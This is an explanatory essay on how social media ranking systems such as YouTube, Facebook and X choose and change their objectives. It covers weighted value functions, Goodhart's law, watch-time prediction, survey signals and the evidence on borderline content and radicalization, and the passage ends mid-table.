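# What changes of objective in social media ranking show about specifying goals for deployed optimizers

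## What a ranking system maximizes, and what a change of objective can show

A ranking system is the software that chooses and orders the posts or videos each user of a social media service sees. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X all run one, because far more posts are available to a user at any moment than the user will read. The software orders posts by a number, and the company decides what that number stands for. An objective is the quantity that a company assigns a system or a team of employees to increase.

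Social media companies have changed their ranking objectives several times. YouTube moved from clicks to a mix of clicks and watch time in 2012. Several services later added predictions of how users would answer survey questions, and in 2018 Facebook adopted a weighted count of likes, comments, shares and similar actions under the name "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Each change gave a new goal to an optimizer, a system that searches for whatever scores highest on some measure, while a very large number of people were using it. Outsiders know an unusual amount about what followed, so the record is useful to anyone who has to specify a goal for an optimizer, including the developers who now train chatbots on users' reactions.

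### From a pool of posts to a score

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, describes on its transparency site how the Facebook feed is assembled. The system first gathers new posts from the user's friends, Pages and Groups, leaving out those that Meta has flagged for breaking its rules. It then draws on thousands of signals about the user and each post, such as how often the user comments on videos and the battery level of the phone. More than 100 prediction models use these signals to estimate how likely the user is to comment on the post, share it, watch its video, or find it worth her time. The system combines the predictions into a "relevance score", sorts the posts by it, and mixes in recommended posts and advertisements.

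The code that X (formerly Twitter) has published for its For You feed has much the same structure. One source supplies posts from accounts the user follows, another retrieves posts from the rest of the service, and a single model predicts the user's reactions to all of them. According to JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which walks through the August 2026 version of the code, the system starts with a few thousand candidates, selects 50 by score, and shows the user 35. The model makes about sixty separate predictions for each candidate.

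Something then has to turn sixty predictions into one number. That is the job of the value function. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with staff of seven large platforms, describe it as typically a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_k w_k \, p_k(u,i)$$

Here $p_k(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ takes action $k$ on item $i$, and $w_k$ is the number of points the company gives to that action.

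Suppose a service counts only likes and comments, and a like is worth 1 point. For a certain user the models predict the following:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment is worth 5 | Score if a comment is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Post A ranks first when a comment is worth 5, and post B ranks first when it is worth 20. The order flips at a weight of 12, where both posts score 0.16. Only the weight changes, while the user, the posts and the prediction models stay the same. Changing the objective of a ranking formula can therefore mean editing one number in a configuration file, which affects every feed on the service. It can also mean adding a term, which requires a new prediction model.

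The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions. In X's August 2026 code, according to JOPR, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, and reporting the post minus 234. (Social Media Today, following Business Insider, gives the same figures for replies and copied links.) Readers who divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes made the common mistake of applying the weights to counts. Because reports are very rare, their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to affect the order. If the model gives a user a 10% chance of liking a post and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.023.

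People usually choose these numbers by hand. *SurvEval*, a fairly typical ranking paper from November 2026, describes a system that automatically learns how to balance its training tasks, but the weights used to add up an item's value are "manually specified". A company might prefer to calculate which weights bring users back most often, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the industry has no agreed way to do this. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, so a company can test only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Records of ordinary use are plentiful, but people who comment a lot differ from people who don't in ways the records don't capture.

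Platforms also adjust the weighted sum to get the final score. X multiplies the score of a second post by the same author by 0.625 and of a third by 0.4375, and cuts the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow by a quarter. Cunningham and colleagues note that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of such extra terms and modifications. So "Facebook maximizes comments" was never literally true of any formula, though it can be a fair approximation if comments have a large enough weight.

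### Six kinds of metric

Likes and comments are only one sort of thing that a platform can measure. Cunningham and colleagues sort the available quantities into six kinds.

| Kind of metric | What it records | Example | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether users keep coming back | Daily active users | A user |
| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Click, like, comment, watch time | A user and an item |
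| Quality metric | A score that does not depend on the viewer | Clickbait or toxicity score | An item |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer about one item | "Is this post worth your time?" | A user and an item |
| User-level survey | A user's answer about overall experience or attitudes | Satisfaction with the service | A user |
| User control | A setting that changes later ranking | "See less like this", mute, block | A user, sometimes an item |

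The last column matters because a value function scores one item for one user. Engagement, quality scores and predicted survey answers fit into it directly. Retention and a person's satisfaction with the service as a whole do not, because neither is a property of a single post. A company that wants people to be glad a year from now that they use its product has to find something it can predict for each post, and hope that it correlates with that long-term satisfaction.

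### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers care about. By that definition, every term in a value function is a proxy. Meta more or less concedes this when it writes that it combines many predictions because no single one is a perfect gauge of a post's value. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley and a co-author of the workshop paper, explained to Justin Hendrix (2024) that a click shows that someone opened an article but not what they thought of it afterwards.

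An imperfect proxy can still be a good one as long as it stays correlated with what it represents. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target. On X, for example, a reply is a reasonable sign of interest when replies have little effect on ranking. Once the formula puts a heavy weight on predicted replies, the feed favours posts that draw replies of any sort, including angry ones, and a reply becomes weaker evidence that the user wanted to see the post. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to users seeing "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger to get a response), as 404 Media reported.

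The law describes a tendency but doesn't specify how far or how fast a given proxy will decay. Formal models of proxies are used to study such questions. Some proxies remain useful even after considerable optimization. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back more than a chronological feed does, which is why companies adopted it.

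### Four things "the objective" can mean

People who argue about what a platform maximizes are often talking about different parts of the company. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels.

| Level | What it governs | Usual time span | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal | What leadership wants the whole company, or a large team, to achieve | Open-ended | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
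| Team goal | What a team's new features must add, in comparison with users who never received them | 6 to 12 months | Change in daily active users, views or quality |
| Launch test | Whether one new feature goes out to everyone | 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Ranking formula | Which post appears above which | Each time a user opens the feed | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

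Each level is a proxy for the one above it and covers a shorter time span. The levels can also conflict. Tom Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that teams often have targets for short-run engagement, while leadership cares most about long-run retention and would give up a significant amount of engagement for a small gain in retention. If that is right, a team can meet its target with a feature that leadership would not have wanted. Pay and promotion add to the pressure to raise engagement, since in many cases companies tie employees' performance reviews closely to it, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy.

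Recent court cases show why it matters whether a speaker means the ranking formula or the company's goal. In August 2026, Tessa Lyons, Instagram's vice president of product, told a Tennessee jury, "Our algorithm is not tuned to maximize time spent" (MLex, 2026). That same month, several US states showed a court in Oakland, California, a 2016 email that gave Instagram's overall company goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*. The two statements could both be accurate, because they are ten years apart and Lyons was describing the formula while the email described a company goal. Even a formula with no term for time will come to favour time spent if the company repeatedly keeps the changes that raise it and drops the ones that don't.

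### Tests, holdouts and natural experiments

Companies usually measure the effect of a change with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. Because assignment is random, any difference larger than chance would produce comes from the change. Most A/B tests are short, so they can miss longer-term effects. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed. Cunningham and colleagues report that time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended, so it didn't show where the decline would have stopped. A holdout addresses this problem by keeping a random group of users on an older version for months or years.

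Neither method captures how producers (anyone who makes content for the platform) respond. Suppose a newspaper has a hundred thousand readers on Facebook and one percent of them are in a test group. The editors have no reason to change their headlines for that one percent, and they probably can't tell that the test is happening. If Facebook changes the formula for everyone, they notice within weeks. Cunningham and colleagues note the same limitation in the platforms' long-running chronological experiments, which measured effects on viewers but not on producers or other users.

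The best reason to study cases where a company changed its objective for the whole service is that only then can every part of the system react. Such a change resembles a natural experiment, in which researchers compare conditions before and after an event that they did not arrange but that altered one condition at a known date. It has no control group, however, so the comparison is weaker than the word "experiment" suggests.

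X's change to its reply weight illustrates most of the difficulties. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Bier said that X had given the reply predictor a "15x boost" on friends' posts in July 2026, and that ragebait then fell by roughly an order of magnitude. But X was worried about ragebait that month, and a company that acts when a problem is at its worst will often see some improvement whatever it does. Other settings may have changed too. After Twitter's first code release, in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University observed that platforms adjust their weights frequently and that Twitter had already updated the published file once. News and user behaviour also change from month to month.

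The figure also comes from a former executive who was answering an unflattering study, and the published code does not quite match his description. By JOPR's reading, a post from a mutual follow gets a bonus of 15 on top of the ordinary reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large, not fifteen. This may just be loose wording in a social media post, but an outsider who had only the post would have overestimated the size of the intervention by a factor of almost four.

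A before-and-after comparison is more trustworthy when other evidence supports it, such as a holdout the company ran at the same time, producers' accounts of changing their work because of the new formula, or a similar result on another platform. Some of the changes of objective have such support, and others have very little.

### Where the evidence comes from

Companies' own posts and papers are the most detailed source on how ranking systems work, but a weaker source on what those systems are for. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at Instagram, write in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* that the goal of ranking there is "to create user value". Nobody could check that claim without knowing which measurements Instagram counts as value. Meta's transparency site lists dozens of prediction models, but in alphabetical order within broad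 groups and without weights. It also deliberately leaves out detail about the signals that identify problematic posts, to avoid helping people who would abuse them. Companies also have little reason to write papers about changes that failed.

Published code is harder to slant, but it also has gaps. CSMaP, a New York University research centre on social media and politics, pointed out that Twitter's 2023 release lacked key parameters and model weights. The August 2026 release does include the parameters that weight each signal, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes TechCrunch. Outsiders still cannot confirm that the live service runs the published code.

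Leaked files avoid the public relations problem, since employees wrote them for one another. Most come from a single source, the Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. These cover one company up to that year, and Haugen was looking for evidence of harm. Staff whose job was to find problems wrote many of them, and an analyst's memo may not show what the company decided. The workshop behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues covered other platforms too, but the discussion was off the record, so some findings depend on what participants from companies the paper does not name said there.

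Court exhibits reveal more of executives' own correspondence, but lawyers pick them to win. In the Oakland case, both sides quoted the same internal survey of teenagers. The states cited the one in five who felt worse after using the apps, and Meta cited the 41% who felt positively. Exhibits may also be incomplete. MLex (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and Meta's lawyers disagreed over passages of a 2023 chat that Meta had blacked out as legal advice. The trial ended without a ruling that might have weighed the exhibits against each other, because Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to end it and settle the claims of 47 states, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

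Outside researchers have no such stake in the result, but they also have less access. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a Stanford-led study that found X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest. Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions in the study but seemed to have a disproportionate influence on what users saw next, according to Slashdot's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. The researchers had to infer that influence from the posts that appeared. Their inference fits X's code, which weights a reply ten times as heavily as a like. Other outside teams have randomly assigned users to a different feed, which gives much firmer evidence about viewers. But they can change the feed only for participants, and everyone who posts on the platform is still writing to suit the company's own formula.

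## Replacing clicks with watch time at YouTube

In its first years, YouTube ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone much the same list. Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, and his team put video views above everything else, training the recommendation system to maximize clicks. Views rose sharply, and Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) reports that the team at first took this for success.

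The team then saw that many viewers were hopping from one video to the next without finishing any. Someone who wanted footage of a recent fight would click on a thumbnail of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. She would try another video, and perhaps another, and each click added a view. The ranking formula maximized clicks, and the team also judged its own work by them, so five attempts to find one video counted as five successes.

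### The change of March 2012

In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), YouTube told creators that, starting the following week, time watched would be the leading indicator for recommendations, although clicks would still count. It made the switch on March 15. In a follow-up post that August, YouTube said it favoured videos that lengthened a viewer's whole session, including whatever she watched next, so the new measure was broader than time spent on a single video.

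Views fell by about 20% in one day. Goodrow gave that figure to Business Insider in 2015 and repeated it in a 2021 post for YouTube. He is the only source for it, though Business Insider also printed a chart of daily views. Because such a large drop came on the day of the change, the change almost certainly caused it. Some producers called to say that the site was broken. One had quit his job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading, and complained that he could no longer pay his mortgage.

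The long-run benefit is harder to establish. Cunningham and colleagues write that YouTube reported a long-term increase in retention, and they cite Goodrow's 2021 post. But Goodrow mentions no such increase there, only YouTube's belief that delivering more value to viewers was more important than the lost views. The nearest support is in Business Insider, where he recalls that just as many people visited the site as before and that watch time rose significantly. Steady visits are reassuring after views fell by a fifth, but they aren't an increase in retention.

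YouTube reported that watch time rose immediately after the change in 2012 and was growing 50% a year by 2015. The immediate rise is decent evidence that the new formula increased watch time as its designers intended. The later growth is weaker evidence, because smartphones and fast connections were spreading in the same years.

### How a model learns to predict watch time

A system that ranks by watch time has to predict how long a viewer would watch each video it might show. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how YouTube did this by adapting logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event.

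Each training example is an impression, meaning one occasion when YouTube showed a user a video's thumbnail and the user either clicked it or didn't. Ordinary logistic regression counts all impressions equally and learns the probability of a click. YouTube's engineers instead gave each clicked impression a weight equal to the time the user then spent watching, and each unclicked impression a weight of 1. One click followed by 200 seconds of viewing counts as much in training as 200 clicks followed by one second each.

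To see what the model learns, take $N$ impressions that look identical to it. Suppose $k$ of them led to clicks, and let $T_i$ be the seconds watched after click $i$. The model has to assign all $N$ the same number $p$, and training picks the $p$ that minimizes the weighted loss:

$$L(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} T_i \log p \;-\; (N-k)\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the odds, $p/(1-p)$:

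$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\sum_i T_i}{N-k} = \frac{E[T]}{1-P} \approx E[T]\,(1+P) \approx E[T]$$

Here $E[T]=\sum_i T_i/N$ is the average watch time per impression, with unclicked impressions counting as zero, and $P=k/N$ is the click rate. The approximations work because few impressions lead to clicks. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, put YouTube's click rate at around 1%. Because of the weighting, $p$ no longer estimates the chance of a click. That doesn't matter, because the system ranks by the odds, which now approximate expected watch time in seconds.

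Suppose YouTube shows each of two videos 1,000 times:

| | Clicks | Seconds watched per click | Click rate | Learned odds | Actual seconds per impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A, misleading thumbnail | 50 | 20 | 5% | 1,000 / 950 = 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Video B, accurate thumbnail | 20 | 200 | 2% | 4,000 / 980 = 4.08 | 4.00 |

A system that ranks by click rate puts A first. The weighted model puts B first, with an estimate almost four times as high as A's, and its estimates are only 5% too high for A and 2% too high for B.

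Covington and colleagues also trained a version that weighted clicked and unclicked impressions equally. Its error was 4.1% higher on a test that paired a clicked and an unclicked video from the same page. If the model scored the unclicked video higher, the clicked video's watch time counted as mispredicted. Because the test measures error in watch time, it confirms that the technique predicts watch time well but doesn't show whether watch time was the right thing to predict.

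The approximation is inaccurate when positive examples are common. Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video app where most of Zhan's co-authors worked, plays videos full-screen without a click first, so the researchers there counted a viewing as positive if it lasted longer than 60% of viewings. With 40% of examples positive, the raw odds would overstate watch time by two thirds. To correct for this, they multiplied the odds by one minus the predicted probability of a positive.

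The new objective also still depends on clicks, since expected watch time is the click rate multiplied by the average viewing time after a click. Suppose the maker of video B switches to a more lurid thumbnail, which triples its click rate to 6% but halves the average viewing time to 100 seconds. Expected watch time rises from 4 seconds per impression to 6. Ranking by watch time demotes a video if its thumbnail makes nearly everyone who clicks leave at once, but a moderately exaggerated thumbnail can still improve a video's ranking.

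### A billion hours a day

In 2012 YouTube's leaders made watch time a company goal as well as a term in the ranking formula, aiming for a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Viewers were then watching a little over four billion hours a month, so the target required roughly a sevenfold increase. YouTube reached it in October 2016, according to *Marketing OKR Examples*, Shortform's summary of the chapter on YouTube in the investor John Doerr's book on corporate goals.

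Much of the final growth in watch time came from small changes. In 2016 the team made about 150, each affecting watch time by around 0.2%. If each one raised it by that much and the gains compounded, the total increase would be about 35%. Viewers can't see a change that small, and nobody would necessarily notice if many of the 150 favoured the same sort of video. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube's corporate metrics also guided most business and technical decisions, including how the company paid its staff.

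Goodrow announced the milestone in 2017 in *You know what's cool?*, where he wrote that the billion hours represented people's enjoyment of the videos. An earlier YouTube test had given him a reason to be more careful. In 2015 the company noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on users' homepages, which the team called "trashy", and began to demote them. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Goodrow's account in Doerr's book, report that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but that after three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a holdout group without the demotion. In his 2021 post, Goodrow reported a gain of 0.5% over two and a half months, probably from the same test.

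The team would probably have rejected this change after a launch test of one or two weeks, because a 0.5% loss was more than twice the size of the gains it was getting in 2016. So even for a company that cared only about hours watched, watch time over three weeks was a poor proxy for watch time over three months. Goodrow doesn't explain why watch time recovered. Perhaps viewers who found fewer trashy videos on the homepage came back more often, which takes time to show up. This is also a single test, and a company is more likely to talk about a demotion if watch time recovered afterward than if it didn't.

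### Regret and the length of videos

Goodrow acknowledges in his 2021 post that time spent watching isn't always time well spent. He describes staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. A model trained on watch time treats viewing the same whether or not the time was well spent. YouTube responded by asking viewers to rate what they had watched and counting only highly rated viewing as "valued watchtime".

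Watch time also depends on video length. Someone who gives up on an hour-long documentary after ten minutes supplies more watch time than someone who plays a favourite three-minute song to the end. In 2012 YouTube assured creators that it didn't matter whether a video lasted a minute or an hour, and warned those stretching their videos that bored viewers would leave. That was a fair warning about padding, but in data from Kuaishou with more than 20 billion observations, Zhan and colleagues found that watch time rose with video length, and that over 11 months the app's impressions shifted progressively towards longer videos. They attribute the shift to the goal of raising watch time, though a change in viewers' tastes could have contributed.

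Some of this tilt is a prediction error that engineers can correct without changing the objective. Because weighted regression gives long viewings more influence in training, the model predicts short ones badly. Zhan and colleagues sorted videos into 30 groups by length and trained a model to predict how a viewing would rank among others in its group, then converted that prediction back into seconds. In a 24-hour A/B test with more than 15 million users in each arm, their method raised watch time by 0.75% over ordinary regression. YouTube's weighted method, adapted to Kuaishou, raised it by 0.18%, and a typical improvement there brings about 0.1%. Better predictions produced more viewing, which suggests that the app had been recommending some long videos people didn't much want. The corrected system still ranks by seconds, so a long video that holds people moderately well can rank above a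 short one they love.

Measuring the percentage watched instead of watch time shifts the bias from long videos to short ones. Saket, Velugoti and Mehrotra studied this problem at ShareChat, an Indian social media company, in *Formulating Video Watch Success Signals for Recommendations on Short Video Platforms* (2023). Counting a view as successful if it lasts more than 20 seconds favors long videos, while requiring it to cover more than half the video favors short ones, because people are more likely to watch 10 seconds of a 20-second clip than 200 seconds of a 400-second one. The researchers also tried comparing each view with others of videos of the same length. Labels built that way correlated better with users coming back, but the correlations were only around 0.1.

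In a September 2026 interview, Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, attributed long videos to viewer demand. He said people increasingly watch on television sets and want longer videos there, so the system recommends them. PPC Land, a marketing news site that reported the interview, objected that YouTube's changes to its home feed also affect which formats people see, and that outsiders can't separate the effects of demand from those of product decisions.

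### Borderline content and the 2019 demotion

"Borderline content" is YouTube's term for videos that come close to breaking its rules, such as one claiming that orange juice cures cancer. Neither watch time nor satisfaction depends on whether a video is accurate. Goodrow admits that someone may be very satisfied by a video claiming the Earth is flat.

He denies, though, that borderline videos are especially engaging. He writes that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than other videos about the shape of the Earth, and that most viewers in YouTube's surveys didn't want such recommendations. This is a good answer to the charge that the company needed borderline content to reach its targets, but a weaker one to the charge that ranking by watch time spread it. A personalized system will recommend a flat-earth video to the few people likely to watch for an hour, even if everyone else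 would quickly leave.

YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend less of this material. Human evaluators judge whether videos are misleading or harmful, with help from experts such as doctors, and a classifier trained on their judgments scores the rest. The system then demotes whatever the classifier marks as borderline, even for viewers who would watch it to the end, so this quality score overrides predicted watch time.

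YouTube reported that US watch time on borderline videos fell by 70% that year, counting only videos recommended from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. Goodrow later said YouTube aimed to keep borderline views that came from recommendations below 0.5% of all views. The 70% drop is large for one added term, but YouTube identifies borderline videos with its own classifier and did not give the number of hours behind the percentage.

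### Whether recommendations radicalized viewers

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in The New York Times in 2018 that YouTube's recommendations led viewers towards ever more extreme material. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2020) provided the best early support for this claim. The researchers used more than 72 million comments to trace people across 349 channels, and found that many who commented on alt-right channels had earlier commented on milder ones. But the comments couldn't show whether recommendations had led people there. When the researchers followed YouTube's recommendations in 2019, without any personal viewing history, they reached alt-right videos only through recommended channels, never through recommended videos.

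*Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019, mostly before the demotion. It found that viewers of far-right videos were a small and stable share of the news audience, and it found no evidence that recommendations systematically drew people to those videos. People's political viewing on YouTube resembled their reading elsewhere on the web. These findings are strong evidence against mass radicalization, but they don't rule out an effect on a small number of people, which may be what matters for violent extremism.

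Later studies better separate the recommender's effect from viewers' own preferences. In *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment, and who often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. In *Causally Estimating the Effect of YouTube's Recommender System Using Counterfactual Bots*, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) had bots copy real users' viewing histories and then follow only the recommendations. On average, the bots then watched less partisan content than the real users did, especially when they had copied a heavy consumer of partisan videos.

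*Auditing YouTube's Recommendation System for Ideologically Congenial, Extreme, and Problematic Recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 automated accounts. The share of recommendations from conspiracy, alt-right and similar channels grew as the accounts watched more, and it grew most for accounts trained on very right-wing videos. That share never exceeded 2.5%, but more than a third of the accounts received at least one such recommendation.

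Since 2019, recommendations seem to have served extreme videos mainly to people who already wanted them. There is less evidence on the years when watch time was the main objective, and the good results from 2020 onwards may partly reflect YouTube's demotion of borderline videos, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Only YouTube could have run the decisive experiment, which would have compared its normal system in 2016 with one that demoted those videos. *A Platform 'Weaponized'* (2022), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, urged the company to be more willing to give researchers data, including random samples of videos.

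### YouTube's stated goal in 2026

In 2026 YouTube's help pages list two goals for the recommendation system: to help each viewer find videos they want to watch, and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". In the September 2026 interview that PPC Land reported, Beaupré said the aim is long-term value, judged by whether people return and feel that the service delivered. He said no single metric indicates value well, citing the example of someone who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes. Clicks, watch time, survey answers, likes and dislikes all still affect the ranking. Their importance varies by person and device, with time spent perhaps counting for more on a television and a like for more on a phone. Beaupré gave no weights, so an outsider can't tell how far watch time still dominates the formula.

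## Asking users what they value: surveys and controls

One way to learn whether viewers were glad they watched a video is to ask them. Jim McFadden, a software engineer on YouTube's recommendations, had watched a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace and thought it very good, but found "nothing really in our data about how much I like this." Arab News reported in November 2017 that YouTube had begun that January to rank videos partly on answers to a continuing survey of nearly 10% of its users. (A spokeswoman later dated the shift towards satisfaction to 2016, according to Fortune.) At the same time, YouTube gave less weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks because people click them for different reasons. Chatbot developers now collect such clicks too. YouTube's chief goal was still to maximize viewing time.

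### From a few answers to a score for every video

Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop on non-engagement signals were already using item-level surveys, which go to a random sample of users. Cunningham and colleagues point out that random sampling is an advantage because it can reach any user, whereas a small minority often produces most of the likes and comments.

YouTube counts a viewing towards "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives the video four or five stars out of five. If someone watches a 40-minute video and gives it three stars, none of the 40 minutes count. Few people rate any given video, so YouTube trains a model on those ratings to predict everyone else's. It keeps some ratings out of the training data to check the model's predictions.

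Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses survey answers to rank videos. Every day Facebook picks viewing sessions at random and asks users how well the video on screen matches their interests, on a scale of 1 to 5. Engineers reduce the answers to yes or no, weight them to correct for who was asked and who replied, and train a small model on them. Its inputs include predictions that the main ranking model already makes, so it can learn a lot from a few thousand answers a day. The model predicts the probability that the user is satisfied with the video. The value function takes this as one more input, modestly boosting videos with a high probability and demoting those with a low one.

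Meta had previously used rules of thumb to infer people's interests from their behaviour. Users agreed 48.3% of the time when those rules marked a video as a true interest, and 63.2% of the time when the survey model did. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. These changes are unsurprising, because the engineers had trained the model to predict answers to the survey question. Total engagement also rose by 5.2%, which is more informative because the question doesn't mention likes or shares.

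### Ranking for engagement and satisfaction together

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, describe how YouTube combined the two sorts of prediction. For each of a few hundred candidate videos, one model predicts engagement (whether the user will click, and how long she will watch) and satisfaction (whether she will like or dismiss the video, and how she will rate it). The system then combines the predictions by "weighted multiplication", with weights that engineers tune by hand. The paper gives no formula, but the usual form is

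$$\text{score} = \prod_k \hat y_k^{\,w_k}$$

where $\hat y_k$ is the prediction for behaviour $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Suppose the model expects a user to watch video A for 8 minutes and give it 2 stars, and to watch video B for 5 minutes and give it 4 stars. If both weights are 1, B wins by 20 to 16. If engineers halve the weight on stars, A wins by about 11.3 to 10. So adding a satisfaction term doesn't settle how much satisfaction counts.

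The team also had to deal with position bias. People tend to click whatever is near the top of the page, even when something further down would suit them better. A model trained on those clicks will score the top videos highest and keep them there, which produces more of the same clicks to train on.

To break the loop, Zhao and colleagues split the prediction into two parts and trained them together:

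$$\text{log-odds of a click} = \text{usefulness}(\text{user, video, context}) + \text{bias}(\text{position, device})$$

A small side network, which the paper calls a shallow tower, learns the second part from the video's position and the type of device. During training, it can account for the extra clicks at the top of the page, so the main network doesn't have to account for them by rating those videos as better. The engineers hide the position in 10% of training examples so that the model doesn't rely on it too much. When the system ranks new candidates, it treats the position as missing for all of them and ranks them by the first part alone.

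In live tests, the side network raised engagement by 0.24%, while feeding the position into the main model as an ordinary input lowered it by 0.07%. The paper reports only engagement for this correction, so it doesn't show whether viewers were any happier. The side network also doesn't address a selection problem in the ratings, which can come only from people who chose to watch the video.

A separate change let each prediction draw on its own mix of several small networks, so that predictions of clicks and ratings did not have to depend on the same features. Compared with a small conventional model, the largest version raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07%. A conventional model as large as that version raised them by 0.1% and 1.89%. At least in this case, YouTube got better ratings without losing viewing time.

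YouTube is still adding predictions. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (2026) describes four, including predictions of likes, dislikes and subscriptions, that engineers added to the system for the sidebar beside a video. These predictions help the shared part of the model learn but are not used in the score.

### Weak predictions and awkward questions

One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of around 0.2 with people's actual answers. That accounts for only 4% of the variation in answers, but it can still be useful when there are many items to choose from. If predictions and answers both follow a normal distribution, the highest of 100 predictions will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the item with that prediction will be about 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 standard deviations better than average. A perfect predictor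 would find an item 2.5 standard deviations better than average. Some of the gap may be noise in the answers, since the same person might rate the same video differently on another day.

Several platforms also found that the same model's accuracy varied by topic (between cats and politics, for example) and by user, and that it might need extra survey data where it was less accurate. If the survey term has a single weight, the model's least accurate predictions affect the ranking as much as its most accurate ones.

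Answers also depend on wording. Several participants had often found significant differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Several also said it was hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and in practice it doesn't separate posts that are somewhat worth it from those that are very worth it. In 2018, one YouTube survey addressed this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". If star ratings bunch this way too, a rule that counts only four- and five-star viewing won't exclude much.

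Some users don't answer surveys. Companies can correct for this by giving more weight to replies from underrepresented groups, but only for characteristics that they record. *USM* (2024) describes a survey model with such corrections, built to limit negative experiences. After launch, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%, so the answers were still of some use despite the remaining errors.

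### "Worth your time" and false content

In 2020 Facebook tested a ranking of political posts that included predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey. Over 15 days, views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This is probably because many people click on or share false political posts that they would not call worth their time if asked. However, the test was short and covered only political content.

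Arab News reported that YouTube's executives expected less from their own survey. If a user says that a video calling the moon landing a hoax was among the best she watched that week, the system will recommend that video and similar ones more widely. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, said, "Users are not asking YouTube to optimize for truth."

Both accounts can be right. People may think poorly of false posts on average while a minority loves them, and a personalized system can show such posts to that minority whether it ranks by watch time or by survey answers. A survey about the viewer's own experience also doesn't measure how a false video affects other people. YouTube therefore needed a separate quality score for borderline content.

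### Asking whether people will come back

In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention, although several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with retention. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provided some such evidence. The researchers, all at Meta, asked people straight after a video how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The question appeared at random, even after videos that users had skipped, so the answers did not come only from people who chose to watch.

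They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025, and ran two older questions separately under the same conditions. They then tried to predict whether each person would return the next day from 28 days of past behaviour, that day's activity and other data, first with the survey answer included and then without it.

| Survey answer added | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
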